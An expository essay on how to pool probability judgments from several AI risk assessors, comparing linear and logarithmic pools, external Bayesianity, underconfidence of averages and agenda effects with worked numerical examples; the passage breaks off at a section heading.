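# Pooling Probability Judgments from AI Risk Assessors Who Share Evidence

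## The problem of combining several risk judgments

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The problem arises whenever someone has to act on the advice of more than one expert. For example, a government may want a single figure from a climate panel for the chance of a given rise in temperature, or a meteorologist may have three weather models that give different forecasts of whether a hurricane will hit Miami. Statisticians have studied the problem formally since at least the early 1960s, and philosophers and computer scientists have since taken it up.

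The people who decide what to do about advanced AI models now face this problem too. Suppose three assessors (a developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator) have examined the same model, and each gives a probability that it will enable some specified harm within a year, say 1%, 3% and 2%. These numbers are invented, and assessors often give their verdicts in words. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The decision-maker, who might be an official with the power to delay the model's release, has to act on the three reports and needs a single number.

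The right way to combine the three estimates depends on what evidence each assessor saw and how likely each thought the harm was beforehand, which the estimates alone don't show. If all the assessors read the same test results and weighed them a little differently, a figure near their average of 2% is sensible. If each found different worrying evidence, and each had thought the harm far less likely beforehand, their combined evidence justifies a figure above 3%, higher than any assessor gave.

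### Odds, priors and likelihood ratios

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 2/3 gives odds of 2, and 1% gives odds of 1/99. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 for a probability of 1/2, about 0.69 for 2/3, and about −4.60 for 1%.

An assessor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Calibration doesn't require an assessor to be well informed. A forecaster who reports the local frequency of rain every day is calibrated, even with no specific information about tomorrow's weather.

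The prior, or base rate, is the probability that someone holds before seeing the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why log-odds are a natural unit for the strength of evidence.

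Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times more likely to come up positive for those who have it than for those who don't. The prior odds of having the disease are 1/999. After a positive result they are 10/999, a probability of about 1%. The log-odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.30.

Suppose the patient also tests positive on a second test of the same quality. If the two tests err independently, the odds go up by another factor of ten, to 100/999, and the probability is about 9%. If the second test errs exactly when the first one does, its result adds nothing and the probability stays at 1%. The same two positive results can therefore give probabilities that differ ninefold, depending on how the tests' errors are related. The difference is this large because probability and odds are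 nearly equal for rare events, so each independent piece of evidence multiplies the probability by almost as much as it multiplies the odds. Most judgments about catastrophic risk involve probabilities in that range.

### The same two reports, different answers

Neyman extends the point from tests to experts. Two experts each start with a prior of 1/2 for some event, see some evidence, and report 2/3. What probability should the decision-maker then assign to the event?

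Raising a probability from 1/2 to 2/3 raises the odds from 1 to 2, so each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. If both experts saw the same evidence, the decision-maker should count it once, and the combined probability stays at 2/3.

Suppose instead that their evidence is independent given the outcome. That is, if you already knew whether the event happens, one expert's evidence would not help you guess the other's. Both ratios then apply in full, so the odds are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which is a probability of 4/5. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose a formula for combining two reports p and q in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, pq/(pq + (1−p)(1−q)). With p = q = 2/3, it gives the same result, (4/9)/(4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5.

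Neyman's own case falls between these two. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the experts estimate the probability that it lands heads tomorrow. Today each expert watches one flip and sees heads. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another head after s heads in n flips as (s+1)/(n+2), so each expert reports 2/3. The combined answer is also 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 3/4 if they watched different flips, because together they then saw two heads in two flips.

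The probability of heads tomorrow is 3/4 rather than 4/5 because today's two flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given tomorrow's outcome. Both carry information about the bias, so they tend to agree. If tomorrow's flip will be heads, the chance that both of today's flips are heads is 1/2. If it will be tails, the chance is 1/6. The pair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first head contributes a factor of 2 and the second only 1.5, because after one head a second is more likely whatever happens tomorrow.

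| What the experts saw | Ratio from the first | Further ratio from the second | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same flip | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Different flips of one coin | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Evidence independent given the outcome | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4/5 |

Both experts are calibrated in every row, but when both report 2/3, the event happens 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5 of the time, depending on the row. A decision-maker who averages the reports of calibrated experts can therefore get an uncalibrated probability.

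The correct combined probability can also be higher than the one obtained by treating the experts' evidence as independent. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with a hypothesis H and two rivals, A and B. Exactly one of the three is true, and each has probability 1/3. One expert has learned that A is false and another that B is false, so both report 1/2 for H. Treating the two findings as independent would give 2/3, but together they rule out both rivals, so the correct probability is 1. The findings complement each other because if H were false, one of the rivals would be true, and the two experts could not both have ruled theirs out.

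Osipov and Osipov then ask what the experts would conclude if they saw each other's number but not the reason for it. For the same reports, the answer depends on how much the experts believe their information overlaps. They would stay at 1/2 if they believed it came from a single source, and go to 1 if they believed it was wholly distinct. If they thought every degree of overlap between those extremes equally likely, they would settle at ln 2, about 0.69.

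Neyman gives an even starker example. Two experts each see one random bit, and the event is that the bits differ. Neither bit is informative alone, so each expert reports 1/2. Together the experts know whether the event occurred, but nobody could tell from their two reports. Real assessments are unlikely to be that extreme, but a milder version could arise if an institute knows that a model could carry out an attack if its safeguards failed, while the developer knows how often they fail.

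In principle, the decision-maker can solve the problem completely by treating the reports as evidence and applying Bayes' theorem. This requires a probability for every possible set of reports, both if the event happens and if it does not. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that someone considering two propositions, with two peers who report in steps of 0.1, faces more than 300,000 elementary possibilities. Hardly anyone has such a detailed model, especially of assessors they have just met. Each pooling rule avoids the need for one by assuming something about how the assessors' evidence is related.

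### Shared evidence, private evidence and other reasons to differ

Shared evidence is evidence that all the assessors have already used, and private evidence is evidence that only one of them has used. Overlap is the extent to which their judgments rest on the same evidence. Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, illustrates private and shared evidence with two cases. In Richard Feldman's case, two detectives work on the same crime, but one holds the evidence against Lefty and the other holds the evidence against Righty. In Adam Elga's case, two friends study the same statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas and reach opposite conclusions.

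AI assessors usually don't match either pair exactly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran its own suite of software tasks, but OpenAI gave it access to the model and its raw reasoning and answered a METR questionnaire. METR therefore had some evidence of its own and some from OpenAI, which is also an assessor.

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how hard it is to combine reports that mix shared and private evidence. The quantity to estimate is a sum of independent signals, each zero on average. Every expert sees one private signal and one common signal that all the experts see, and reports the total of the two. If two experts both report 3, the true sum could be 3 (a common signal of 3 and private signals of 0) or 6 (a common signal of 0 and private signals of 3). With many experts,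 no formula that uses only the reports can guarantee a worthwhile improvement over ignoring them. Asking experts to predict a colleague's report solves this problem. An expert will predict the common signal, because the colleague's private signal is unknown to them and averages zero. The decision-maker can then subtract the common signal from each report to get the private signals, and add those together with the common signal, counted once.

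Assessors can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with who saw what. Eder separates a person's total evidence from their reasoning commitments, meaning the way they judge how strongly evidence supports a claim. Priors are a further source of difference. Suppose that one assessor reports 1% and another 0.2%. At least three histories fit:

- Both started at 0.1% and saw the same test result, which one took to have a likelihood ratio of 10 and the other a ratio of 2.
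- Both saw the same result and agreed on a ratio of 10, but one started at 0.1% and the other at 0.02%.
- Both started at 0.1% and saw different, independent results, one with a ratio of 10 and the other with a ratio of 2.

In the first two histories, the assessors share one piece of evidence and disagree about how to read it or what probability to start from, so a figure between 0.2% and 1% is reasonable. In the third, they don't disagree and have two pieces of evidence between them. The ratios multiply to 20, so the combined probability is about 2%, which is higher than either reported figure.

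The combined probability depends on the prior, even when all the assessors share the same one. Suppose two assessors with independent evidence both report 1%. If they started from a prior of 0.1%, each assessor's evidence raised the estimate, and the combined probability is about 9%. With a prior of 5%, the same reports mean that the evidence lowered the estimate, and the combined probability is about 0.2%.

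Easwaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can always separate evidence from reasoning. They give the example of two people who sort chicks by sex without being able to explain how. Looking at the same chick, one is 70% confident that it is male and the other 90%. They have the same view of the bird but may be responding to different cues, and neither can say whether they are. The same paper discusses David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dosage, after allowing for possible errors in the calculation. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% confident of the same dosage. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but it clearly should rise.

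The two doctors may well have read the same chart, but the second doctor's separate calculation is still evidence about whether the first made a mistake. Similarly, if two AI assessors separately analyse identical test logs, their agreement is some evidence that they analysed the logs correctly. It is no evidence that the logs themselves are reliable, because they may be misleading in ways that affect both analyses.

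### What the combined number is for

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that which pooling rule to use depends on the context and on the intended status of the combined opinion. They pose three questions for anyone choosing a rule.

A combined probability can be a consensus or a compromise. In a consensus, every member of the group adopts it as their own. In a compromise, the members keep their separate opinions and use the combined probability only when they act for the group. The case of the AI models is closer to a compromise, since the developer, the institute and the evaluator can go on disagreeing after the decision-maker has settled on a number. Unlike a committee's compromise, however, the number has to serve as the belief of someone outside the group, who wants to learn from the assessors and does not need to represent them.

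Dietrich and List also ask whether the combined opinion should be justified on procedural or epistemic grounds. On procedural grounds, it should represent the individual opinions fairly, which might mean giving every assessor an equal say. On epistemic grounds, it should reflect the evidence and track the truth, regardless of who holds the evidence. These aims conflict when one assessor is much better informed than the rest. They also conflict in Neyman's example, where two experts both say 2/3. If their evidence is independent, 4/5 is the right probability to believe, even though it represents their opinions poorly. A decision-maker who wants to know how dangerous a model is has an epistemic aim, so a pooling rule for AI risk should be judged by that aim. Fairness between the assessors may matter for other reasons, such as keeping all of them willing to take part, but it has no bearing on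 how likely the harm is.

Dietrich and List's remaining question is whether the opinions rest only on shared information or also on private information. They defend geometric (logarithmic) pooling when everyone has the same information, and multiplicative pooling when each person's information is private apart from a common background. They find no epistemic case for the linear average, even with extra weight for the more competent. If the three bodies exchange their files before reporting, however, their private evidence becomes shared. Each report then reflects all the evidence, and multiplying the reports together would count it three times.

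Dietrich and List acknowledge that many cases lie in between, and that neither of the two rules they defend is justified in those cases. Two assessors may share some evidence that the third lacks, as when a developer briefs an outside evaluator but not the government. Private evidence may also be correlated, as when an institute and an evaluator run separate tests on the same model. Their position is much the same as that of Neyman's experts, who watch separate flips of the same coin.

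## The linear pool

The most common way to combine probabilities is to average them. A linear pool is a weighted average of the assessors' probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Here p₁ to pₘ are the reports of m assessors, and the weights w₁ to wₘ are never negative and sum to 1. In the hypothetical example, the developer reports 1%, the institute 3% and the outside evaluator 2%, so equal weights give 2%. A decision-maker who trusts the institute twice as much as either of the others would use weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and get 2.25%. If one assessor has all the weight, theorists call the rule a dictatorship. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) point out in *Opinion Pooling* that this can be reasonable, for example when the head of an intelligence agency has seen every report and each officer has seen only some.

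Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to the statistician Mervyn Stone (1961), "or even Laplace", and *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* also credits French (1956). Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) say in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the version with equal weights is the most popular way to combine expert forecasts.

### Two axioms that lead to averaging

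One way to choose a pooling rule is to write down requirements, or axioms, that a good rule should meet, and see which rules meet them. The axioms concern possible worlds, which are the mutually exclusive ways things could turn out, and events, which are sets of worlds. Suppose an AI model will enable a cyberattack, a biological attack or neither, but not both. There are then three worlds, and "some attack" is an event that contains two of them.

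Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event, such as a cyberattack, to depend only on the assessors' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if the assessors agree on the probability of every event, the pooled probabilities match theirs. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are more than two possible worlds, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both axioms.

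The proof starts from eventwise independence, which makes the pooled probability of each event a function of the list of reports for that event. Let x be the list of reports for a cyberattack and y the list for a biological attack, so that x + y is the list for "some attack". Pooled probabilities must add in the same way, so the function for "some attack", applied to x + y, must equal the function for a cyberattack applied to x plus the function for a biological attack applied to y. If every assessor rules out one kind of attack, its pooled probability must be zero, and "some attack" must then have the same pooled probability as the other kind. The events therefore all share one function D, with D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). A function whose values stay between 0 and 1 can satisfy this equation only if it is a weighted sum of the reports with non-negative weights. The weights sum to 1 because every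 assessor is certain that one of the three worlds will come about.

This argument needs at least three possible worlds so that x and y can vary separately. On a single yes/no question, an assessor who gives the harm a probability of p must give its absence 1−p, and the only remaining constraint is that the two pooled probabilities sum to 1. Many rules satisfy both axioms in that case, including the median and the logarithmic pool. Elkin and Pettigrew omit the three-world condition from their statement of the theorem, but it matters for AI risk because a decision-maker often wants a single probability for one harm, and the axioms then give no reason to prefer the average.

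The function D also has to be the same for every event, which rules out giving assessors more weight on the subjects they know best. Suppose one assessor gives 10% to a cyberattack, 20% to a biological attack and 70% to neither, and another gives 20%, 10% and 70%. If the first is the expert on cyberattacks and the second on biology, a decision-maker might use the first assessor's 10% for a cyberattack, the second's 10% for a biological attack, and the 70% they both give to neither. These figures sum to 90%, but the probabilities of the three outcomes have to sum to 100%.

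McConway also proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to a property called marginalization. The agenda is the set of events under consideration, and a rule has the marginalization property if removing events from the agenda before pooling gives the same result as removing them afterwards. An example from Elkin and Pettigrew shows that the logarithmic pool lacks this property. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, Stefan gives them 1/3 and 1/6, and both give no rain 1/2. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each world and rescales the results to sum to 1. It gives no rain about 51% when applied to all three worlds, but 50% when the agenda distinguishes only between rain and no rain. The linear pool gives 50% both times.

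### The case for averaging

The marginalization property protects the decision-maker against agenda manipulation. In Dietrich and List's example, adding "hail" to the agenda cannot change the pooled probability of snow. Similarly, having the assessors report on more kinds of AI catastrophe separately could not change the pooled probability of an AI catastrophe, provided that their own estimates of the total stayed the same. The rule is also easy to apply because the decision-maker can deal with one event at a time.

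In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed the research on forecasting and concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Winkler and Poses (1993), quoted by Lichtendahl and colleagues, found that for yes/no events, simple averages seemed to do at least as well as more complex methods.

Elkin and Pettigrew add that an average always lies between the lowest and highest reports, and that a group's estimates often fall on both sides of the truth. This argument suits estimates of a quantity, such as a distance, better than it suits probabilities of a single event. The event either happens (1) or doesn't (0), so every report is on the same side of the truth.

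Averaging is exactly right when the assessors rely on rival models, one of which is correct, and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who asks two experts about a claim, gets answers of 10% and 1%, and doesn't know which to trust. If one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, then by the ordinary rules of probability the claim has a probability of 1/2 × 10% + 1/2 × 1% = 5.5%. Each model's weight is the decision-maker's probability that the model is correct.

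For example, two assessors might agree about everything a model can do, but one assumes criminals will be able to steal it and the other assumes they won't. Each reports the risk given their own assumption. Dietrich and List's view that averaging has no epistemic justification is too strong for a case like this, since the average is the probability the decision-maker ought to believe.

On this reading, the weights should change as evidence comes in. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a result by Raiffa (1968) in which each assessor's old weight is multiplied by the probability they had assigned to the evidence, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. If something happens that the 10% expert thought twice as likely as the 1% expert did, equal weights become 2/3 for the 10% expert and 1/3 for the 1% expert. With fixed weights, pooling before updating can give a different answer from pooling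 after.

The rival-models defence works only if each assessor reports what follows from one model, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Careful assessors usually do allow for that. An expert who reports 10% after giving some credence to a colleague's more optimistic model has already done part of the averaging, and there may be no single assessor who is "the right one". *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* offers another reading of the weights, equating them under certain assumptions with truth-conduciveness, a notion from Condorcet's theorem about how reliably juries reach correct verdicts.

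### Why averages are underconfident

Averaging works badly when assessors have different evidence. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless one forecast has all the weight.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 AI models are dangerous in some specified way. One assessor knows only this base rate and reports 2% for every model. The other runs a test that flags 100 models, of which 11 are dangerous. Of the 900 it doesn't flag, 9 are dangerous. This assessor reports 11% for the flagged models and 1% for the rest. Both assessors are calibrated, but their average is 6.5% for the flagged models and 1.5% for the others. The average is too close to 2% in both cases because half of it comes from the assessor who knows only the base rate.

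Now suppose the first assessor also runs a test as good as the second's, and the two tests err independently. Each assessor reports either 11% or 1%, so there are three possible combinations.

| The two reports | Models out of 1,000 | Average | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 11% | 14 | 11% | 43% |
| 11% and 1% | 172 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 1% and 1% | 814 | 1% | 0.5% |

The average is about right when the tests disagree. When they agree, it is too low for models that both tests flag and too high for models that neither test flags. The error is large in the first row, where a decision-maker who relied on the average would think about one model in nine was dangerous, when the true figure is more than two in five.

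In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend Ranjan and Gneiting's result to forecasts of any quantity and use variance to explain it. An assessor who knows only the base rate gives the same report every time. The more evidence a calibrated assessor has, the more their reports vary from case to case. Someone with the whole group's evidence should therefore give reports that vary at least as much as the best-informed member's, but the average of the group's reports never varies more than the most variable member's. In the table's example, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points for each assessor's reports, 2.2 for the average and 5.3 for the correct probabilities.

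Underconfidence here means being too close to the base rate, not too close to 50%. For a rare harm, an underconfident figure is often too low. Satopää and Ungar propose to correct underconfidence by extremizing, which moves the average further from the base rate. The median and other measures of central tendency have the same fault. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that, under mild conditions, such measures stay inefficient even with a very large number of forecasters, including when random errors distort their forecasts.

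Averaging is good at reducing measurement error, as Satopää and Ungar note, but combining what different people know is a different task. If two assessors read the same test logs and each makes small random mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel out in the average.

The theorem also applies only to calibrated assessors. If they are overconfident, their reports are too far from the base rate and averaging pulls them back, so the two faults partly offset each other. This may be one reason simple averages do well in practice. It is hard to know how much this offset helps with AI catastrophes, because nobody can check an assessor's calibration on events that have hardly ever happened.

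### Events that the assessors consider independent

Linear pooling can also create a correlation between two events that every assessor considers independent. Suppose a harm requires a model to be capable of an attack and its safeguards to fail. One assessor gives each of these events a probability of 10%, and the other gives each 50%. Both assessors consider the events independent, so they put the probability of the harm at 1% and 25%. The average is 30% for each event and 13% for both. If the events were independent under the pooled probabilities, the probability of both would be 30% × 30% = 9%.

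Elkin and Pettigrew explain that, with two assessors, this happens unless one assessor has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of at least one of the events. They regard it as a fault, and cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli (1996) that a group whose pooling rule behaves this way will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But the pooled probabilities are coherent, so a sure loss is possible only if the group also accepts bets at other odds, such as those that follow from its members' shared belief that the events are independent. An outside decision-maker who uses only the pooled probabilities doesn't face this problem.

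Dietrich and List doubt that a pooling rule should always preserve independence. Two events may look independent to everyone by accident, and there is little reason to preserve a judgment that doesn't reflect how the events are causally connected. They add that the logarithmic and multiplicative pools don't always preserve independence either, so this test doesn't count in favour of either of them.

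If the assessors hold rival models, the correlation makes sense and the 13% is correct. Learning that the safeguards had failed would be evidence for the more pessimistic assessor's model, so it would raise the probability that the attack was within the AI's abilities.

The result in the example also depends on which events are pooled. Averaging the two figures for the harm gives 13%, while averaging the figures for each of its two causes and multiplying the averages gives 9%. Dietrich and List object to eventwise independence on related grounds. The pooled probability of "snow or wind" should arguably depend on what people think about snow and about wind, and not only on their figures for the combination. To address this, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), they pool the basic events first and let the results constrain the probabilities of the others. Under a variety of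 assumptions, this approach still leads to linear pooling.

### One high report among low ones

Suppose three assessors put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. With equal weights, the average is about 10.4%. The highest report contributes 10 percentage points, and the other two together contribute less than 0.4. If the most optimistic assessor reported one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points. Whatever the other two reported, the average would not fall below 10%.

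This helps when the assessors have rival models and the decision-maker can't tell which is right. The correct figure then has a one-in-three chance of being 30%, and an official who would delay a release at a risk of 5% should delay this one. It also limits the damage when an assessor calculates a tiny probability without considering that the calculation might be wrong.

The linear pool's effect on assessors' incentives is more mixed. A developer that wants to release its model gains little by lowering its report from 1% to zero, since this reduces the average by only a third of a percentage point. But an assessor who wants to stop the release can raise the average by nearly 10 points by reporting 30% instead of 1%.

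The linear pool's insensitivity to low reports is a fault when those reports rest on evidence that the pessimist lacks. Suppose all three assessors started from a prior of 30%, the one who still reports 30% has learned nothing, and the other two have strong, independent evidence that the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds by both likelihood ratios gives a probability of about 0.002%, thousands of times lower than the average. If the prior was instead 0.1%, the most optimistic assessor has learned nothing, and the other two have independent evidence of danger. The same calculation then gives about 81%. The average is 10.4% in both cases because the linear pool does not use the prior.

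## The logarithmic pool and external Bayesianity

A logarithmic pool averages the assessors' log-odds instead of their probabilities. For reports of 0.1%, 1% and 30%, it gives about 1.6% with equal weights, compared with 10.4% for the linear pool. It also responds far more to low reports. If the most optimistic assessor reports one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the logarithmic pool falls tenfold, to about 0.16%, while the linear pool barely changes.

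For a yes/no event, the formula is

pooled log-odds = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₘlₘ

Here l₁ to lₘ are the assessors' log-odds, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Equal weights give the geometric mean of the odds, which is the mth root of their product. The developer, institute and evaluator who report 1%, 3% and 2% have odds of 1/99, 3/97 and 2/98, and the geometric mean is about 0.0185, a probability of 1.8%.

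With more than two possible worlds, the pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each world x and then rescales:

pooled probability of x = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₘ(x)^wₘ

The constant c makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1. With only two worlds, dividing the formula for "yes" by the formula for "no" cancels c and leaves the weighted geometric mean of the odds, so the two definitions agree.

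The choice between the two pools matters little for moderate probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares many rules on reports of 30% and 80%, for which the linear pool gives 55% and the logarithmic pool 57%. The gap is much wider when some reports are close to zero.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, interpret the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. To see why, suppose that all the assessors start from prior log-odds l₀, and that assessor i's evidence adds an amount eᵢ. Since the weights sum to 1, the pooled log-odds are

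l₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

The logarithmic pool keeps the full prior and adds the average strength of the evidence to it. The decision-maker can pool the judgments this way without knowing the prior.

The average of the assessors' log-odds is exactly right if they all have the same evidence, one of the cases Tammet and colleagues list. Their formulas also cover assessors who exaggerate. If two assessors start from a probability of 1/2, have independent evidence and each report twice the log-odds that their evidence supports, the average is also exactly right. But when the evidence differs and nobody exaggerates, the pool is too cautious. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, observes that weights summing to 1 implicitly assume maximum redundancy between the sources. Two experts who both report 2/3 get a pooled probability of 2/3 whether they watched the same coin flip or different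 ones.

### Pooling before or after the news

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool concerns how it handles new evidence that everyone receives. Albert Madansky introduced external Bayesianity in 1964, in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, as the requirement that a group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling and then updating on common evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling.

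Suppose two assessors put the probability of a harm at 1% and 20%. The developer then publishes the logs of an incident, and everyone agrees that the logs have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the harm. The decision-maker can pool the old reports and apply the ratio to the result, or ask both assessors to update and then pool their new reports, which would be 4.8% and 55.6%.

| With equal weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
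|---|---|---|
| Pool of the original reports | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Pool first, then update | 37.0% | 20.1% |
| Update first, then pool | 30.2% | 20.1% |

The order makes no difference to the logarithmic pool, but it changes the linear pool by almost seven percentage points.

Dietrich and List argue that a rule without this property invites manipulation, because someone can influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. With a linear pool, a developer who wanted a low figure would publish the incident logs before the assessors reported, so that the decision-maker arrived at 30.2% rather than 37.0%. The developer would do better to withhold reassuring evidence until after they reported. With a likelihood ratio of 1/5, the linear pool gives 2.5% if the assessors update first and 2.3% if the decision-maker updates the pooled figure instead.

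The linear pool fails the test because its weights stay fixed. The assessor at 20% considered the incident more likely than the assessor at 1% did, in a ratio of 1.8 to 1.04, so Raiffa's method of reweighting changes weights of 1/2 each to about 0.63 and 0.37. Averaging the updated reports with these new weights gives 37.0%, the same as pooling first. A decision-maker who thinks one of the two assessors has the right model should use this figure.

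### Why the weights must sum to one

Common evidence with a likelihood ratio of L adds ln L to every assessor's log-odds. If the assessors update first, the pooled log-odds are

w₁(l₁ + ln L) + … + wₘ(lₘ + ln L) = (w₁l₁ + … + wₘlₘ) + (w₁ + … + wₘ) ln L

If the decision-maker pools first and then updates, the result is (w₁l₁ + … + wₘlₘ) + ln L. The two results are equal for every L only if the weights sum to 1.

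The same argument works for any number of worlds. Updating multiplies each assessor's probability for a world by the likelihood of the evidence in that world. Pooling then raises this likelihood to the power w₁ + … + wₘ, so the likelihood stays unchanged only if the weights sum to 1.

If two assessors each had a weight of 1, updating before pooling would count the incident logs twice and multiply the odds by 25 instead of 5. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) makes the same substitution and acknowledges that its proposed product rule isn't externally Bayesian. Weights that sum to more than 1 can still be right when the assessors have different evidence, which is what extremizing assumes.

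### When the logarithmic pool is the only choice

In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula under certain regularity conditions. The theorem concerns probability densities, which describe beliefs about a continuous quantity, such as the cost of an accident.

In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) call the main condition the likelihood principle. Apart from rescaling, the pooled density at any value must depend only on the assessors' densities at that value, through the same formula for every value. They also assume that every assessor's density is positive everywhere.

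Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described every externally Bayesian rule and gave conditions under which the result must be a geometric average. In Koliander and colleagues' statement of the theorem, the formula may differ from one value to another, but the rule must preserve unanimity. Without that requirement, the pool can include an extra fixed factor, such as the decision-maker's own opinion. For discrete outcomes, it can even have negative weights. Roche rejects negative weights because the pool could then rank one hypothesis above another when every assessor ranks them the other way round.

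People sometimes omit these conditions when they cite the result. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends the logarithmic pool for combining prior distributions, mainly because it is externally Bayesian, and describes it as the only rule with that property. But as Dietrich and List explain, a logarithmic pool can have weights that depend on the reports and still be externally Bayesian, as long as common evidence never changes the weights. For example, a rule could give less weight to an assessor whose log-odds are far from everyone else's. Common evidence moves all the log-odds by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change, and neither do the weights. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions needed to exclude such rules technical and not compelling in themselves.

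The theorems give even less reason to choose the logarithmic pool when there is only one yes/no question. Taking the median report and always taking the highest report are also externally Bayesian rules, because adding the same amount to every assessor's log-odds adds that amount to the median and to the maximum. A decision-maker who wants one probability for one harm has a good reason to avoid fixed-weight averages of probabilities, but needs a further reason to prefer the logarithmic pool to the median, such as the fact that the median ignores how far the other reports are from it.

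### An argument from scoring rules

Neyman and Roughgarden derive the logarithmic pool differently, using proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns forecasters a score based on the probabilities they gave and the actual outcome. It is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting honestly. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

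Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject hires experts and pays each one their score multiplied by their weight. If the forecaster reports the logarithmic pool, their own score is ln c plus the weighted sum of the experts' scores, so their profit is ln c whatever happens. Any other report would lower the probability of at least one outcome, and with it the forecaster's worst-case profit. With experts at 1% and 20%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.07.

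The same reasoning leads to the linear pool if payments follow the quadratic rule, which penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The choice of pool then depends on which errors matter. The logarithmic rule treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while the quadratic rule treats them as almost the same. For a catastrophic harm that difference matters, which favours the logarithmic rule.

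Seeking the distribution closest to all the assessors' distributions leaves a similar choice between the two pools, because the usual measure of closeness, Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the direction of the comparison. *Information from coincidences* shows that the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average divergence in one direction, and Koliander and colleagues obtain the linear pool from the other.

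### Dividing the outcomes

The logarithmic pool lacks the marginalization property, so its result can depend on how finely the decision-maker divides the outcomes. Suppose two assessors both put the probability of an AI-enabled attack at 10% but disagree about what kind to expect. The pooled probability of an attack is 10% if the decision-maker treats all attacks as one outcome, but lower if each kind is a separate outcome.

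| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Assessor B | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

The geometric means are 3%, 3% and 90%, which sum to 96%, and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the last row. The pooled probability of an attack is about 6.3%, although both assessors gave 10%. If the decision-maker had asked only about "an attack", the pool would have given 10%. The lower figure doesn't violate unanimity preservation, which applies only when the assessors agree about every event.

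In general, splitting an outcome lowers its pooled probability if the assessors disagree about how to divide it. A model can therefore look safer because the harmful outcomes were split, or more dangerous because the harmless ones were. For this reason, a decision-maker who uses the logarithmic pool should choose the categories before seeing any reports.

The lower figure can be reasonable. If A has evidence against a biological attack and B has evidence against a cyberattack, together these make any attack less likely. But if A and B have the same evidence and read it differently, their disagreement about the type of attack is no reason to think an attack less likely.

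Ruling out an outcome causes no such problem. Roche notes that removing a hypothesis leaves the ratios between the remaining pooled probabilities unchanged. If everyone learned that a biological attack was impossible, the pooled odds of a cyberattack against no attack would still be 3 to 90. Merging outcomes causes the problem because the geometric mean of sums generally differs from the sum of the geometric means.

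### The veto of a single zero

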